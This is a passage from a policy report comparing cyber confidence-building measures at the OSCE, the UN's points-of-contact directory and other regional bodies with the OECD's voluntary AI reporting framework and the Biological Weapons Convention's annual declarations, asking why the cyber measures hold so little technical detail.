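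Pleil finds that measures with a concrete output are easier to track. Under the OSCE's measures, for example, a state has either named a contact point or not, and the secretariat can check by sending a message. But Measure 4 could cover a new law, a speech at the UN or an investment in cables. An outsider cannot easily tell which of these a state did because of the measure, and no single body has a complete list of such actions. States may also exchange information in closed meetings, which leaves little public trace.

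A measure that is easy to track may still do little to prevent conflict. The secretariat does not record how often states use the contact list for real incidents, so the public evidence consists of a few examples that governments have chosen to report. Kazakhstan used the network to request information from another state during a cyber incident. The Czech Republic used it during the COVID-19 pandemic to warn other states of attacks on hospitals. Pleil argues that success should not be judged by such outputs alone, because regular dialogue itself builds trust. She may well be right, but that standard makes it hard to show that the measures are ineffective. She acknowledges that nobody can calculate how many cyber operations the measures deterred or kept from escalating.

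### Adopting a measure

In 2017 states decided to work on the cyber measures they had and, for the time being, not to add more. The next year the chair of the working group introduced "Adopt-a-CBM", in which a state or group of states takes responsibility for a measure and works out how to put it into practice. Adopters write discussion papers, send questionnaires to the other states and organise exercises or training.

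Germany and Switzerland, for example, adopted measure 3 and drew up the procedure for requesting a consultation. The United States adopted measure 13, Serbia measure 9, and Canada and Kazakhstan measure 4. The scheme thus turns vague wording into practical steps without a new negotiation among all 57 states. It also leaves most of the work to volunteers. Pleil identified 26 adopters for 11 of the 16 measures. She found too little data on measure 2, which attracted less interest than others.

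She does not name Russia among the adopters, though the identities of some are not public. The measures are meant to reduce mistrust between rivals, but if mostly Western states and their partners develop the procedures, Russia may feel little obligation to use them, even though it agreed to the texts.

### The work since 2022

This work has continued since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, which stopped most work under the Vienna Document. The expert group normally meets four times a year, one more than measure 11 calls for. In 2023 the OSCE trained 34 participants from Eastern Europe, the South Caucasus, Central Asia and Mongolia in reporting vulnerabilities, at a course in Istanbul that included an exercise run by the Dutch cyber security centre. The secretariat has helped Ukraine, Moldova and Uzbekistan with incident scales, and in 2025 it published a handbook on them.

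Some states have become more active because of the war. Germany has used the contact network since May 2022 to tell other states about major incidents, citing "heightened geopolitical tensions in the OSCE area". One was a 2023 attack on a company that runs computer systems for towns in North Rhine-Westphalia. The warnings are useful to the states that receive them, but sending them is not the same as two adversaries clearing up a suspected attack.

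The cyber measures probably survived in part because they require little of states. They include no inspections or obligatory data exchange, so a state that dislikes them can share less without a formal break. Cyber security has also remained one of the few topics on which cooperation continues at the OSCE, which is deadlocked on most others.

Neither the 2013 nor the 2016 decision on the sixteen measures mentions AI, and the OSCE's list of its cyber decisions ends in December 2017. Pleil's account, which runs to late 2025, includes no OSCE cyber project on AI. On the OSCE's military side, the discussion that Spain announced in early 2025 is not known to have led to a CBM on AI. States could still raise AI under the existing measures, for instance by describing AI-assisted hacking as a threat under measure 1. The measures would not cover the targeting software in a tank, because they concern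 threats to and through ICT rather than weapons.

### Cyber measures in other regions

The Organization of American States (OAS), with 35 members across the Americas, set up a working group on cyber CBMs in 2017 and now has eleven measures. According to Pleil, it concentrates on training and on putting global commitments into practice in the region, with support from its secretariat. Some of its measures only reaffirm earlier commitments. Neither Russia nor China is a member.

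The ASEAN Regional Forum, a security dialogue in the Asia-Pacific, includes the United States, China and Russia. It agreed a work plan on ICT security in 2015 and began carrying it out in 2018. No dedicated office supports the work, so the states that sponsor a measure must organise it themselves, mostly as workshops. Of the three bodies, only the OSCE includes both Russia and the United States and has staff to run and test a contact network.

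Two newer sets of measures differ considerably from the OSCE's. The Conference on Interaction and Confidence Building Measures in Asia adopted five cyber measures in 2021, and China and Russia have coordinated the work since 2022. These measures are broader than the OSCE's, with aims such as promoting "trust and confidence", and have led mainly to workshops. In 2024 the Economic Community of West African States adopted only three, on sharing documents, contact points and awareness of threats. All twelve members quickly named their contacts, and the Community encourages them to name the same ones they give to the UN's global directory.

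## The UN's cyber measures and its directory of contact points

A UN expert group first mentioned national contacts for ICT crises in 2013, and the directory to which the West African states send their contacts opened in 2024. The directory is the most concrete result of the UN's work on cyber CBMs.

Two kinds of UN body did that work. A Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) consists of experts sent by a limited number of governments, fifteen in the early groups, while an Open-ended Working Group (OEWG) is open to every member state. Both adopt reports by consensus, so a single government can block one. Dominioni and Persi Paoli (2026), in *Unpacking the United Nations Open-Ended Working Group on ICT*, count six expert groups and two working groups on ICT security since 2004. Four of the expert groups and both working groups agreed on reports.

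### What each report added

The first expert group, which the UN set up in 2004, examined what ICTs meant for national security and military affairs, according to the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA). Its members also considered whether to discuss the content of information or only the infrastructure that carries it. They could not agree on a report.

The second group did agree, under a Russian chairman and with experts from the United States and China. The United Nations' *Report of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2010) cited growing reports that states were developing ICTs "as instruments of warfare and intelligence", and warned that the victim of an attack often has to infer the attacker's identity from circumstantial evidence. It recommended, among other things, CBMs "including exchanges of national views on the use of ICTs in conflict", but did not specify what those views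 should cover. A government might have explained, for instance, whether its forces would spare hospital networks in a war, or who had to approve an attack on a power grid.

*Confidence-building measures* (Dominioni, 2026) shows that the next two groups concentrated on incidents and contacts. In 2013 the experts recommended that states share more information about ICT security incidents and tell one another whom to contact. They also wanted direct exchanges between national computer emergency response teams. In 2015 they proposed a directory of contacts and invited states to say which kinds of infrastructure they regard as critical.

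Two reports followed in 2021. The sixth and last expert group separated cooperative measures from transparency measures and explained in more detail how contacts could work. The first working group, which met from 2019 to 2021, extended the discussion to all member states. It asked those that had not yet named a national contact to consider doing so, and kept the idea of a global directory open. It also concluded that its own dialogue was a CBM. This is a low bar, because it counts a meeting as a result, but many states belong to no regional organisation with cyber measures, and the UN talks were their only regular exchange on the subject.

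The second working group met from 2021 to 2025 under Burhan Gafoor, Singapore's ambassador to the UN. In 2022 states agreed to create the directory. In 2023 they settled its rules and drew up a first list of four global measures, and in 2024 they added four more. In their final report, in 2025, they passed the directory and the measures on to a permanent body.

### What became of the idea about conflict

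None of the eight measures mentions the use of ICTs in conflict. According to Dominioni, delegations in the second working group often spoke in favour of voluntary exchanges on national approaches and doctrines. A few proposed that states be open about their cyber capabilities, but the idea won no further support. He groups it with others that states found too intrusive, such as compulsory message templates and an international council to establish who was behind an attack.

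The 2010 idea survives in weaker forms. Under measure 3, states may share concept papers and information on institutions "with relevance to international security". A government could send a paper on how its forces would use ICTs in a war, but the measure does not call for one. States also publish their positions on how international law applies to ICTs, sometimes including the law of armed conflict. These papers probably come closest to what the experts had in mind, because a government may explain in them what it believes it may lawfully attack. However, they show which rules a government accepts and little about its units or tools. The UN talks deal with them under international law, separately from CBMs.

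In the threats chapter of the United Nations' *Final report of the open-ended working group* (2025), states recalled that a number of them are developing ICT capabilities for military purposes. They added that the use of ICTs in conflicts between states is becoming more likely and has already happened in several regions. The chapter on CBMs contains no measure that responds to these developments. Similarly, doctrine appeared in a 2012 OSCE draft but not in the final measures.

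### The eight global measures

| | Measure | What states may do under it | Agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Contact points | Name national contacts for the global directory and use it | 2023 |
| 2 | Dialogue | Keep exchanging views with one another, in their regions and at the UN | 2023 |
| 3 | Information sharing | Share strategies, policies, laws and good practice, for instance through UNIDIR's online Cyber Policy Portal | 2023 |
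| 4 | Joint work on CBMs | Develop CBMs together and practise them | 2023 |
| 5 | Partnerships on capacity | Exchange information on how states help one another to improve ICT security | 2024 |
| 6 | Training | Hold regular seminars, workshops and courses | 2024 |
| 7 | Critical infrastructure | Exchange information and good practice on protecting it | 2024 |
| 8 | Private sector | Strengthen partnerships between governments and companies | 2024 |

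All eight UN measures are voluntary, and a state could satisfy most of them by attending a workshop. The first four combine recommendations from earlier reports, and only the first has a detailed procedure. Each of the four from 2024 consists of a heading and a sentence or so on why the activity could build trust.

None of the eight measures calls for restraint. A separate list of eleven voluntary norms covers that, and the United Nations reprinted it in 2024 with a checklist for implementing them. One norm is that a state should not harm the systems of another state's emergency response teams. Another is that a state should not intentionally damage critical infrastructure through ICT activity "contrary to its obligations under international law". These would count as constraint measures by Puscas's test. UN members have thus accepted a norm close to what Lithuania failed to get into the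 OSCE's measures, although the reference to international law lets each government argue that a particular attack was lawful.

The UN's list leaves out two subjects that the OSCE's measures cover, vulnerability reporting and common terminology. China, the Netherlands, the Czech Republic, Singapore and other states wanted a measure on reporting vulnerabilities, but the subject was put in the guidance on norms instead. Others, including Iran and Argentina, suggested a common glossary. Opponents said it would take a lot of time and fail, and the OSCE's attempt at common definitions suggests that their concern was reasonable. States settled for sharing their national views on terms.

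### How the directory works

The United Nations published the directory's rules in 2023 as an annex to the working group's second progress report. Each state can name a diplomatic contact and a technical one. The diplomatic contact may come from whichever agency handles international cooperation, and the technical contact may be the national emergency response team. Either can be an office or a named person. The state supplies a telephone number, an email address and the contact's working languages.

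UNODA runs the directory on a protected website, and governments obtain logins through their missions in New York. Contacts exchange confidential information through whatever channel the two sides agree on, and the site does not store it. Diplomatic and technical contacts each write to their counterparts abroad, although the rules encourage the two contacts within each country to coordinate. Neither side should share what it learns without the other's consent.

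On 8 January 2024 UNODA invited governments to nominate contacts. According to Digital Watch's *Global POC directory established by OEWG on ICT security* (2024), 92 had done so when the directory opened on 9 May. The contacts held their first meeting that day. Early in 2025 Digital Watch reported 116 participating states and nearly 300 individual contacts. The latest available figure, from Digital Watch's *Advancing the UN Global Intergovernmental Points of Contact Directory* (2025), is more than 120 states by October 2025. That is over three-fifths of the UN's 193 members, a much lower share than in the OSCE's network.

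Every six months UNODA sends all the contacts a test message, or "ping". In the first, on 10 June 2024, it asked for confirmation within 24 hours, according to Dominioni, although the 2023 rules allow 48. If a contact does not reply, UNODA tries to reach the government and get it to update its contact details. A reply confirms that someone reads the messages, but not that this person could say anything useful in a crisis.

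Gafoor convened simulation exercises for the contacts on four days in March 2025, with support from UNODA, UNIDIR and the International Telecommunication Union, the UN's telecommunications agency. Participants practised the diplomatic and technical roles, and states have since asked UNODA to hold such exercises regularly.

In the same month, UNODA circulated an example message template. States noted it in their final report and agreed to keep discussing it. They want any template to stay voluntary, so that filling in a form does not delay an urgent message. Dominioni lists agreement on a standard template among the matters still open.

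Much of this follows regional practice. States that have already named contacts for a regional directory are encouraged to give the UN the same ones, and members of the same regional organisation can use whichever directory they prefer. By Dominioni's count, delegations mentioned the OSCE 81 times and the OECD once in the working group's debates on CBMs.

### An attack on a port

Suppose the computers that direct the cranes at a South American port stop working, and engineers find malicious software controlled from a server in a Southeast Asian country. The two countries share no regional organisation, so the global directory is the obvious place to look for a contact.

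The port country's technical contact finds its counterpart in the directory and telephones or emails. Under the suggested procedure, the contact gives a name and affiliation, describes the incident as fully as possible and asks for more information. They also indicate how urgent the matter is, propose a channel for further messages and name the agency that will handle the case. The contact does not have to name a suspect, and might simply report that the cranes stopped at 4.10 a.m. and give the server's address. They might also ask the other team to find out who rents the server and to preserve its records.

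The recipient can answer immediately, or it can promise to look into the matter and estimate when it will reply, then agree on a channel and name its own lead agency. Meanwhile, the port country's diplomatic contact can write to its counterpart to explain that the government is asking for help and is not accusing anyone. Either diplomat can take the matter to more senior officials if the exchange goes badly.

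A state that receives a request does not have to answer it, and decides for itself how to respond and what to include. The time limits apply only to UNODA's test messages, so a real request could wait for weeks. Acknowledging a message does not mean accepting its account of what happened. The rules also repeat the 2021 expert report's point that telling a state that someone is using its territory for a wrongful act does not in itself imply that the state is responsible.

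This lets an innocent government help without appearing to admit guilt. It helps the port country much less if the other country's own armed forces rented the server. That country's emergency response team might not know about the operation, and would probably not be free to disclose it if it did. The directory has no separate category for military contacts. The port country would then receive only a polite acknowledgement, and could not tell whether the other side was hiding something or just slow. It would at least have a record that it had asked before accusing anyone.

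### Disputes over sovereignty, accusations and scope

Some governments feared early on that a UN scheme might let others interfere in their affairs. In 2022 Nigeria and the Democratic Republic of the Congo insisted that CBMs must not intrude on sovereignty. Dominioni also names the United States and China among the states that hesitated over the directory. The doubts he lists include concerns about the UN's budget, overlap with regional networks and respect for sovereignty. States got past these doubts by agreeing in 2022 only that the directory should exist and leaving the details for later.

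A message that points to a server in another country can easily sound like an accusation. In the debates of late 2023 and 2024, some states objected to using the directory to pass political judgement on others. There was also concern about proposals to add real-time information sharing and a way of settling disputes. Dominioni cites Russia, Thailand, the EU, the United Kingdom and New Zealand but doesn't specify who raised which objection. The compromise in the final report is that technical requests should be "factual and objective in nature". Nobody is responsible for deciding whether a request meets this standard, though one that gives a server's address and the time of an attack presumably would, and one that blames an intelligence service presumably would not.

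Russia and Western states have disagreed mainly about what should accompany the directory. In 2023 Russia submitted its own proposal for the directory, co-sponsored by Belarus and Nicaragua. Germany submitted a paper on using it for communication, information sharing and exercises, on behalf of fifteen states that included Brazil, Kenya and Singapore. Russia and Iran later suggested a further CBM on supply chains and access to markets. At the last session the United States, the United Kingdom and the Netherlands were among those that resisted proposals linking CBMs to market access, and several delegations wanted the text deleted. A measure on market access could have affected export policy, which may explain the resistance. The final report only takes note of proposals on access to ICT security products and tools.

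France, the Netherlands and Ukraine wanted states to put the eight existing measures into practice before adding more. South Africa and South Korea agreed, so this was not only a Western position. On other questions, states did not divide along the usual lines. The United States and China, for example, were both wary of proposals to give companies and other non-governmental bodies a formal role, such as contact points for the private sector. China spoke on CBMs twenty times, more than any other delegation. Russia spoke seventeen times and the United States nine.

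### The Global Mechanism

The working group's successor is the Global Mechanism, a permanent body on ICT security open to all member states. Earlier groups had fixed terms, and each needed a new mandate from the General Assembly. The Mechanism works in five-year cycles that end with a review conference, and it takes decisions by consensus. Under the Mechanism's founding terms, the directory is a "voluntary standing tool", so it no longer depends on a temporary group. At the organisational session in March 2026, members elected Egriselda López of El Salvador to chair the Mechanism for 2026–2027, according to Digital Watch's *UN launches Global Mechanism on ICT security, elects chair for 2026–2027*.

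The UN Global Mechanism held its first full session in New York from 20 to 24 July 2026. CADE's *EU outlines priorities for confidence-building measures at UN Global Mechanism on cybersecurity* (2026) reports that the EU called for early implementation of the existing CBMs. NAIIS, a Russian association that took part in a preparatory meeting, reports in *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026) that Russia pressed for legally binding agreements and an improved directory. Russia also proposed cyber exercises under UN auspices to help developing countries. Both the EU and Russia therefore support the directory.

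Smaller states had more practical worries. In the United Nations' *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism*, an automatic transcript of part of the debate, Vanuatu's delegate said that the same few officials must operate a growing number of channels. Besides the directory, these include a round-the-clock network under the UN Convention against Cybercrime and direct links between emergency response teams. Vanuatu asked for clear guidance on which channel serves which purpose. Argentina's delegate said that the directory's success would depend both on ping tests and on states having enough confidence to use it when it matters.

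Tonga told the meeting that partners sent help quickly after an attack on its health system in 2025. It later joined Australia and New Zealand in publicly naming those they held responsible. Tonga strongly supports the directory, but this help came through close relationships it had built over years. It remains unproven that the directory can produce similar help between governments that barely know each other, let alone between rivals.

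States have so far discussed AI at these meetings as a threat to ICT security. In the 2025 final report they noted that language models and other generative AI have made malicious activity easier, for instance through AI-generated malware and deepfakes. They also stressed the need to secure AI systems and their training data. The passage does not cover AI in weapons, which other UN bodies discuss, and the report's chapter on CBMs does not mention AI. CADE's *Access Now urges UN Global Mechanism on ICT Security* (2026) reports that the campaign group Access Now urged the Mechanism in July 2026 to address AI-related security risks, but the Mechanism has not agreed a CBM on AI.

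The Mechanism's two thematic groups could discuss such questions in more detail and send recommendations to the full session. UNODA has scheduled their meetings for 7–11 December 2026. Argentina wants the first group to work on implementing the CBMs, including early warnings of incidents, and the second to identify the skills and resources that states need for this.

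## The OECD's voluntary reporting on digital security and AI

While states at the UN have discussed AI mainly as a threat to their networks, the OECD has persuaded dozens of companies and other organisations to publish accounts of how they test and release AI systems. It has also advised governments on cybersecurity since the early 1990s. Both activities resemble confidence building, because participants volunteer information or adopt shared practices so that others can trust them. But the OECD keeps both separate from military security, and its staff have described the boundary.

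### What the OECD means by digital security

The OECD adopted its first Recommendation on the security of information systems in 1992 and now maintains seven on digital security. Recommendations are not legally binding, but the OECD describes them as political commitments that adhering governments should do their best to carry out. The OSCE's cyber measures are similar in form.

The OECD's 2022 Recommendation on managing digital security risk defines digital security as "the economic and social dimension of cybersecurity". It advises leaders to assess risks continuously, choose security measures proportionate to those risks and prepare for incidents. A hospital that followed this advice would work out what would happen if criminals locked its patient records, decide how much of that risk it could accept, and plan how to keep operating on patients while the records were locked.

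Bernat and Crean, two OECD officials, set out the limits of the OECD's role most clearly in a chapter on its cybersecurity work. They divide cybersecurity into technical operations, prosperity, the fight against crime, and national and international security. They place "confidence-building and other measures" to contain armed conflict in cyberspace under national and international security, and name the UN's expert and working groups as the bodies that deal with it. The OECD works on prosperity, and they describe the other dimensions as "beyond the mandate of the OECD". This is strong evidence that the OECD regards cyber CBMs as the work of other organisations.

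The OECD's work on digital security is not completely separate from national security. Bernat and Crean write that national strategies should take account of the need to safeguard national and international security. They also count activities such as energy supply as critical partly because disrupting them could harm national security. The 2022 Recommendation applies at all levels of government and neither mentions nor exempts defence ministries. A defence ministry could use it to protect its payroll system, but would have no duty to tell a foreign government about it.

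### Software flaws and the governments that keep them

The OECD's most practical advice concerns vulnerabilities. The OSCE's measure 16 encourages responsible reporting of these flaws but doesn't explain how it should work. *Good Practice Guidance on the Co-ordination of Digital Security Vulnerabilities* (Bernat, 2023) describes the steps. Suppose an independent researcher discovers that anyone can take control of a common type of hospital infusion pump. She first informs the manufacturer through the contact listed in its published disclosure policy, with enough documentation for its engineers to reproduce the flaw. The manufacturer keeps her informed while it writes and tests a fix. If it doesn't respond, or the two disagree, she can turn to a co-ordinator, often a computer emergency response team. Ideally, the public learns of the flaw only after hospitals can install the fix.

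Bernat wrote for policymakers and deliberately left out technical detail, but the procedure depends on such detail. The manufacturer cannot repair the pump without knowing how the attack works. The researcher can safely give that detail because her report goes to the company that can fix the flaw and to very few others.

The OECD's *Encouraging Vulnerability Treatment* (2021) describes how some governments complicate this arrangement by finding or buying vulnerabilities, keeping them secret and using them for criminal investigations, espionage or preparation for armed conflict. Many experts think that intelligence, defence and police agencies can outbid manufacturers for the most valuable flaws. If a company with customers in several countries warns only the governments it trusts about a flaw, others can accuse it of endangering their people, but if it warns all of them, one may turn the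 flaw into a weapon.

The 2021 paper suggests strictly separating the office that receives vulnerability reports from the agencies that carry out attacks. The United States and the United Kingdom have published the procedures they use to decide whether to disclose a flaw or keep it secret. In 2022 the OECD adopted a Recommendation on vulnerabilities that encourages countries to work together to reduce the "grey market" in which brokers sell flaws to agencies that carry out attacks. The OECD therefore discusses offensive operations where they make civilian software less safe, but it does not ask states to tell one another which flaws they have stockpiled.

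### The AI Principles and the incident framework

The OECD's AI Principles are also a Recommendation, adopted in 2019 and revised in 2024. They cover subjects including human rights, transparency, safety and accountability. One passage, which reappears in a note to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0*, concerns risks "in conditions of normal use, foreseeable use or misuse, or other adverse conditions". An army could apply this passage as written to a tank's targeting software, since fog and smoke are adverse conditions. But the principle sets no test that the software must pass, and governments that endorse it do not have to report what their armed forces have done to follow it.

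In 2025 the OECD also published a common framework for reporting AI incidents. Its 29 criteria cover details such as the harm done and the AI system involved, so that governments can compare reports from different countries. Many of the criteria would also suit military incidents, such as a drone hitting the wrong vehicle. However, the framework does not oblige defence ministries to report anything to their foreign counterparts, and incident sharing between rival states is a separate proposal.

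### The Hiroshima questionnaire

The OECD's AI reporting scheme began with the G7, which launched a process on advanced AI at its 2023 summit in Hiroshima. Later that year the G7 adopted a voluntary code of conduct with eleven actions for developers. In 2024 it asked the OECD to find a way to monitor whether organisations applied the code. The OECD tested a questionnaire that summer and opened it to all eligible organisations in February 2025.

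The first version, the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*, had 39 questions in seven sections. Companies explained how they identify risks, protect their models from theft, document what their systems can do, handle incidents and label AI-generated content. They also described their safety research and their work for wider social benefit. The OECD's *How to complete the HAIP Reporting Framework* estimates that completing the framework takes three to four hours. None of the questions concerned military or defence use, although Microsoft and some other participants also sell to armed forces.

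The OECD launched the second version of its reporting framework in May 2026. It has more tick boxes and separates the organisations that build models from those that build applications or use them. Companies can now report, for example, whether they require extra safeguards once a model reaches a dangerous level of ability in cyberattacks or in chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear matters. Their answers cover what customers or criminals might do with a model, but do not show whether the company supplies an army.

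By 30 November 2026 the OECD had published 60 reports, 25 in 2025 and 35 in 2026, from 44 organisations. The participants include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, as well as the Paris transport operator RATP and a Korean preparatory school. None is from Russia or China. An organisation can take part only if its country belongs to the OECD or to the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental group, or adheres to the AI Principles.

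More organisations have pledged to report than have done so. According to the OECD (2026), more than 50 had promised by the May launch to complete the new form. One was Safran.AI, part of a French aerospace and defence group, but its report was not among those published by the end of November. Its answers would have shown how much a company with close military ties is willing to disclose.

### How technical the answers are

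OpenAI's answer about testing is a good example of the level of detail. OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) explains that the company has people attack its models before release to provoke harmful behaviour, a practice known as red-teaming. Before launching GPT-4o, it worked with more than 100 outside testers from 29 countries, who spoke 45 languages between them. The report links to a separate document on the model for the testers' findings. It also names the kinds of measurement that OpenAI uses, such as how often its systems flag an output, but the answer does not give the figures.

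The OECD's reporting form encourages companies to mention their testing without giving the results. In 2025 it asked whether their public documentation included test results and significant limitations in performance, and a company could answer yes without repeating any results.

The reports are also hard to compare. Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, studied the first 24, which ran from 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen described practices across the whole company, ten combined this with information on particular models, and one focused on specific models. A third of the reports relied heavily on links. In an earlier study, researchers at the University of Tokyo interviewed eleven of the participants and heard objections to ranking or scoring the reports.

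The companies did provide useful information about their methods. In its analysis of the first round, the OECD (2025) found that many were developing more sophisticated ways to evaluate risks, and that larger technology firms tended to have more advanced practices. But the OECD relied on the companies' own descriptions. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, OECD staff check only that an organisation is eligible, has answered every question and has provided working links. The OECD can remove an organisation from its list for giving inaccurate information, but it does not look for inaccuracies itself. It also forbids participants to include confidential or proprietary information, which excludes much of what an engineer would want to know.

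### How this compares with the security bodies

The documents support only part of the conclusion that the OECD collects technical information but has no military remit, while the OSCE and the UN have a security remit but collect little technical information.

| | Who reports | Most technical content | What others check | Armed forces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **OECD's Hiroshima reports** | Companies and other organisations | How they test, secure and release AI systems | Eligibility, completeness and links | No question in the 2025 form |
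| **OSCE cyber measures** | States | Vulnerabilities and their remedies | Whether contacts reply | Only if a state volunteers it |
| **UN cyber measures** | States | Details of an incident, when a state asks for help | Whether contacts reply | Only if a state volunteers it |
| **Vienna Document** | States | Type, calibre and weight of weapons | Units and equipment, by inspection | Its main subject |

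The OECD has no military remit. This is well documented for digital security, and the 2025 AI reporting form is consistent with it. The cyber confidence-building measures also fit the contrast, but the Vienna Document, which includes data on weapons, does not.

The OECD's technical reporting comes from companies, and its member states do not supply anything comparable about their own systems. The companies mostly describe procedures, much as a state describes its cyber strategy to the OSCE. The OECD asks better questions about testing than the OSCE or the UN, but it receives few measurements in reply.

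### A company's question put to an army

One of those questions could nevertheless be useful between states. In question 2.A of the 2026 form, the OECD asks organisations to describe how they decide to deploy an AI system, including who has the authority, what evidence that person needs, what caveats apply to the test results, who must approve the decision and what safeguards must exist first.

An army answering this about tank software that ranks targets for the crew might write that the head of land equipment decides whether to use it, after reading a report from a test unit outside the project. That unit must have tried the software by day, at night and in snow, with civilian vehicles in view. A military lawyer and the brigade commander must also agree. One company of tanks uses the software for six months before the others receive it. The crew approves every shot, and the army suspends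 the software if it marks a civilian vehicle as a target.

A neighbouring state would learn far more from this than from the Vienna Document's data on the same tank. It would also learn what the army requires before it trusts the software, which Egel's proposed register of autonomous functions would omit. If one of the tanks later fired across the border by mistake, the neighbour could ask whether the army had completed these steps and had since suspended the software, but it still would not know how often the software was wrong.

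The army would have good reasons to write less. Its list of test conditions omits fog, and an enemy might conclude that fog is a good time to attack. An official who noticed this would probably replace the list with "a wide range of conditions", and the OECD's ban on confidential information would justify the change. A company has a reason to write more, up to a point, because a detailed report may win customers. Outsiders can also check many commercial AI products against the company's report, but only the army and its suppliers can try out the tank's software.

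Companies complete the form once a year, which suits a product with a steady market but would be another problem for military AI. An army might install an update in the week a crisis begins, leaving its neighbours to rely on a description of the previous version.

A form for states would probably need to treat decision-making and evidence differently. An army could publish who decides and who must approve, since many already publish similar doctrine. It could withhold the evidence and share some of it privately after an accident, when another government most needs a reason to believe its explanation. The OSCE or the UN could borrow the OECD's wording without involving the OECD. Russia and China might still object to the source, since neither belongs to the G7, which commissioned the OECD's form.

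## Why the cyber measures contain little technical detail

An army filling in a form like the OECD's would have to decide how much to reveal about its tests. Governments don't face that decision under the cyber measures, because neither the OSCE's list nor the UN's calls for information on how a military system works, including the design, testing or performance of tools that the reporting state might use against others. The technical content of the measures is limited to other subjects. OSCE states exchange definitions of terms and encourage people to report flaws in commercial software, and a technical contact in the UN directory may pass on the address of a server used in an attack that has already happened.

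Researchers and diplomats attribute the lack of technical detail to several causes, including the secrecy of cyber tools and a shortage of engineers in delegations. The Biological Weapons Convention is a useful test of these explanations. Like cyber tools, biological research can serve peaceful or military ends and is hard for outsiders to inspect, yet states agreed decades ago to exchange information about it every year.

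### The biological declarations

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) entered into force in 1975 but has no inspectorate. In 1986 its members agreed to exchange information every year to reduce "ambiguities, doubts and suspicions". Experts from 39 states met for about two weeks in 1987 to design the forms for these exchanges, according to the BWC Implementation Support Unit's *History and operation of the confidence-building measures* (2022). States added several forms in 1991 and dropped one, on contacts between scientists, in 2011, leaving six.

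| Form | What states report | Nearest cyber measure |
|---|---|---|
| **A, part 1** | Name, location and general description of high-security laboratories and others doing closely related work | None |
| **A, part 2** | National research programmes on biological defence | None |
| **B** | Unusual disease outbreaks, with the type of disease, the area and the number of cases | Details of an incident, if a state chooses to send them |
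| **C** | How the government encourages scientists to publish relevant research | None |
| **E** | Laws and regulations | UN measure 3, on strategies, policies and laws |
| **F** | Past offensive and defensive programmes | None |
| **G** | Factories that produce vaccines | None |

Much of this describes organisation and facilities, so it is only partly technical detail in the strict sense. But a foreign biologist who reads that an army institute works on anthrax vaccines in a high-security laboratory learns something specific about a military programme. The cyber equivalent would be a yearly list of the units that develop attack tools, with their locations and a general description of their work. States could compile this list without describing the tools themselves.

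Participation in the biological exchange was poor for decades. *BWC confidence-building measures*, by Shearer, Potter and colleagues, finds that no more than half of the members submitted a return in any year until 2021. Returns rose to 106 in 2023 and a record 113 in 2024, or about three in five members, according to CBW Events' independent report *Confidence-building and transparency at WG6* (2025). The BWC Implementation Support Unit's 2025 background document lists 108 returns for 2025 by 12 September and expected a new record.

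UNIDIR's specialists blamed the poor record mainly on unwillingness. CBW Events' *Confidence-building and transparency plus taking stock* (2025) reports that Bhutan disagreed in August 2025 and named a lack of resources as the main obstacle. The small UN unit that serves the Convention has trained 1,888 people to fill in the forms since 2022, and the number of members that had never submitted a return fell from 62 in 2020 to 35 in August 2025. These figures give Bhutan's view some support, because unwilling governments would probably not have responded to training.

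The quality of the returns is a separate problem. The preprint of *BWC Confidence-Building Measures* (Shearer and colleagues, 2024) raises concerns about whether returns are complete and accurate. About two-thirds of the 2025 returns were open only to other members, and few members read them, which limits how much reassurance even detailed returns can give. In the United Nations' *The Sixth Session of the Working Group* (2025), an automatic transcript, the head of the UN unit describes a poll of about 60 officials who handle the Convention in their own countries. It found that 29 per cent never looked at other states' returns, 30 per cent hardly ever did and 7 per cent did so regularly.

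The forms are also old, and states have not revised them since 1991 apart from minor changes in 2011. Ireland wants regular reviews so that the forms keep up with technology. Russia wants to add vaccine factories for animals and military biological work that states carry out in other countries. It complained that states with such programmes abroad disclose nothing about them, so a proposal for a new reporting category can also serve as an accusation. Iran objected to the proposed review channel as unnecessary. When the members met again in August 2026, the group discussing the forms had no specific outcome to report by midweek, according to CBW Events (2026). The BWC Meeting of States Parties' *Draft report of the 2025 Meeting of States Parties* (2025) schedules the next session for 7–11 December 2026.

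### Tools that lose their value

The most common explanation for the lack of detail about cyber tools is that disclosure can make them useless, whereas a tank's gun fires just as well after a rival learns its calibre. Many cyber tools rely on a flaw that the maker of the target's software does not know about, often called a zero-day vulnerability. If an army told its neighbours how such a tool worked, one of them could warn the manufacturer, which would release a fix. The tool would then be useless against anyone who had installed the fix.

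Detailed descriptions of cyber tools can also help criminals. Hitchens and Gallagher (2018), in *Building Confidence in the Cybersphere*, note that the WannaCrypt ransomware, which hit thousands of businesses in 2017, was based on tools stolen from the US National Security Agency. Unlike a tank's data sheet, a precise account of an attack tool gives a thief much of what is needed to build one.

This explains why no government would hand over working details of a particular tool, but not why the measures also leave out the size of cyber units, their budgets and their rules, which a software fix cannot make worthless. Some attackers also don't need secret tools. Pleil describes a technique called "living off the land", in which intruders enter through an ordinary service such as Windows Remote Desktop and then use administrative programs already installed on the victim's computers. Such an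 operation depends mostly on skill. The attackers would still want to hide which networks they had entered, but saying in general terms that their unit uses the technique would do them little harm.

The negotiating record also contains little evidence that states left out technical detail to protect tools that lose their value once others know about them, though the motive is plausible. When a few states proposed at the UN that governments be open about their cyber capabilities, the resistance that Dominioni describes was about sovereignty and keeping measures voluntary. Delegations may have worried about their tools and not said so, because objecting to describing them would come close to admitting they had some.

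### Software that nobody can count

Another explanation is that states cannot count or inspect cyber capabilities. An inspector under the Vienna Document can walk across a field and count 300 tanks. Malicious software has no physical presence, and its owner can copy it in seconds. States have not agreed on what a cyberweapon is, so they would not know what to count. The same scanner that an intruder uses to find weak points also helps a hospital's staff find and repair them.

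An inspector checking a state's stock of unknown flaws would need technical access to its national systems, and could expose the flaws in the process. Pleil notes that states accept intrusive visits elsewhere, such as International Atomic Energy Agency inspections of nuclear sites. But nuclear inspectors mostly check material that the state has declared, and the material remains just as usable afterwards.

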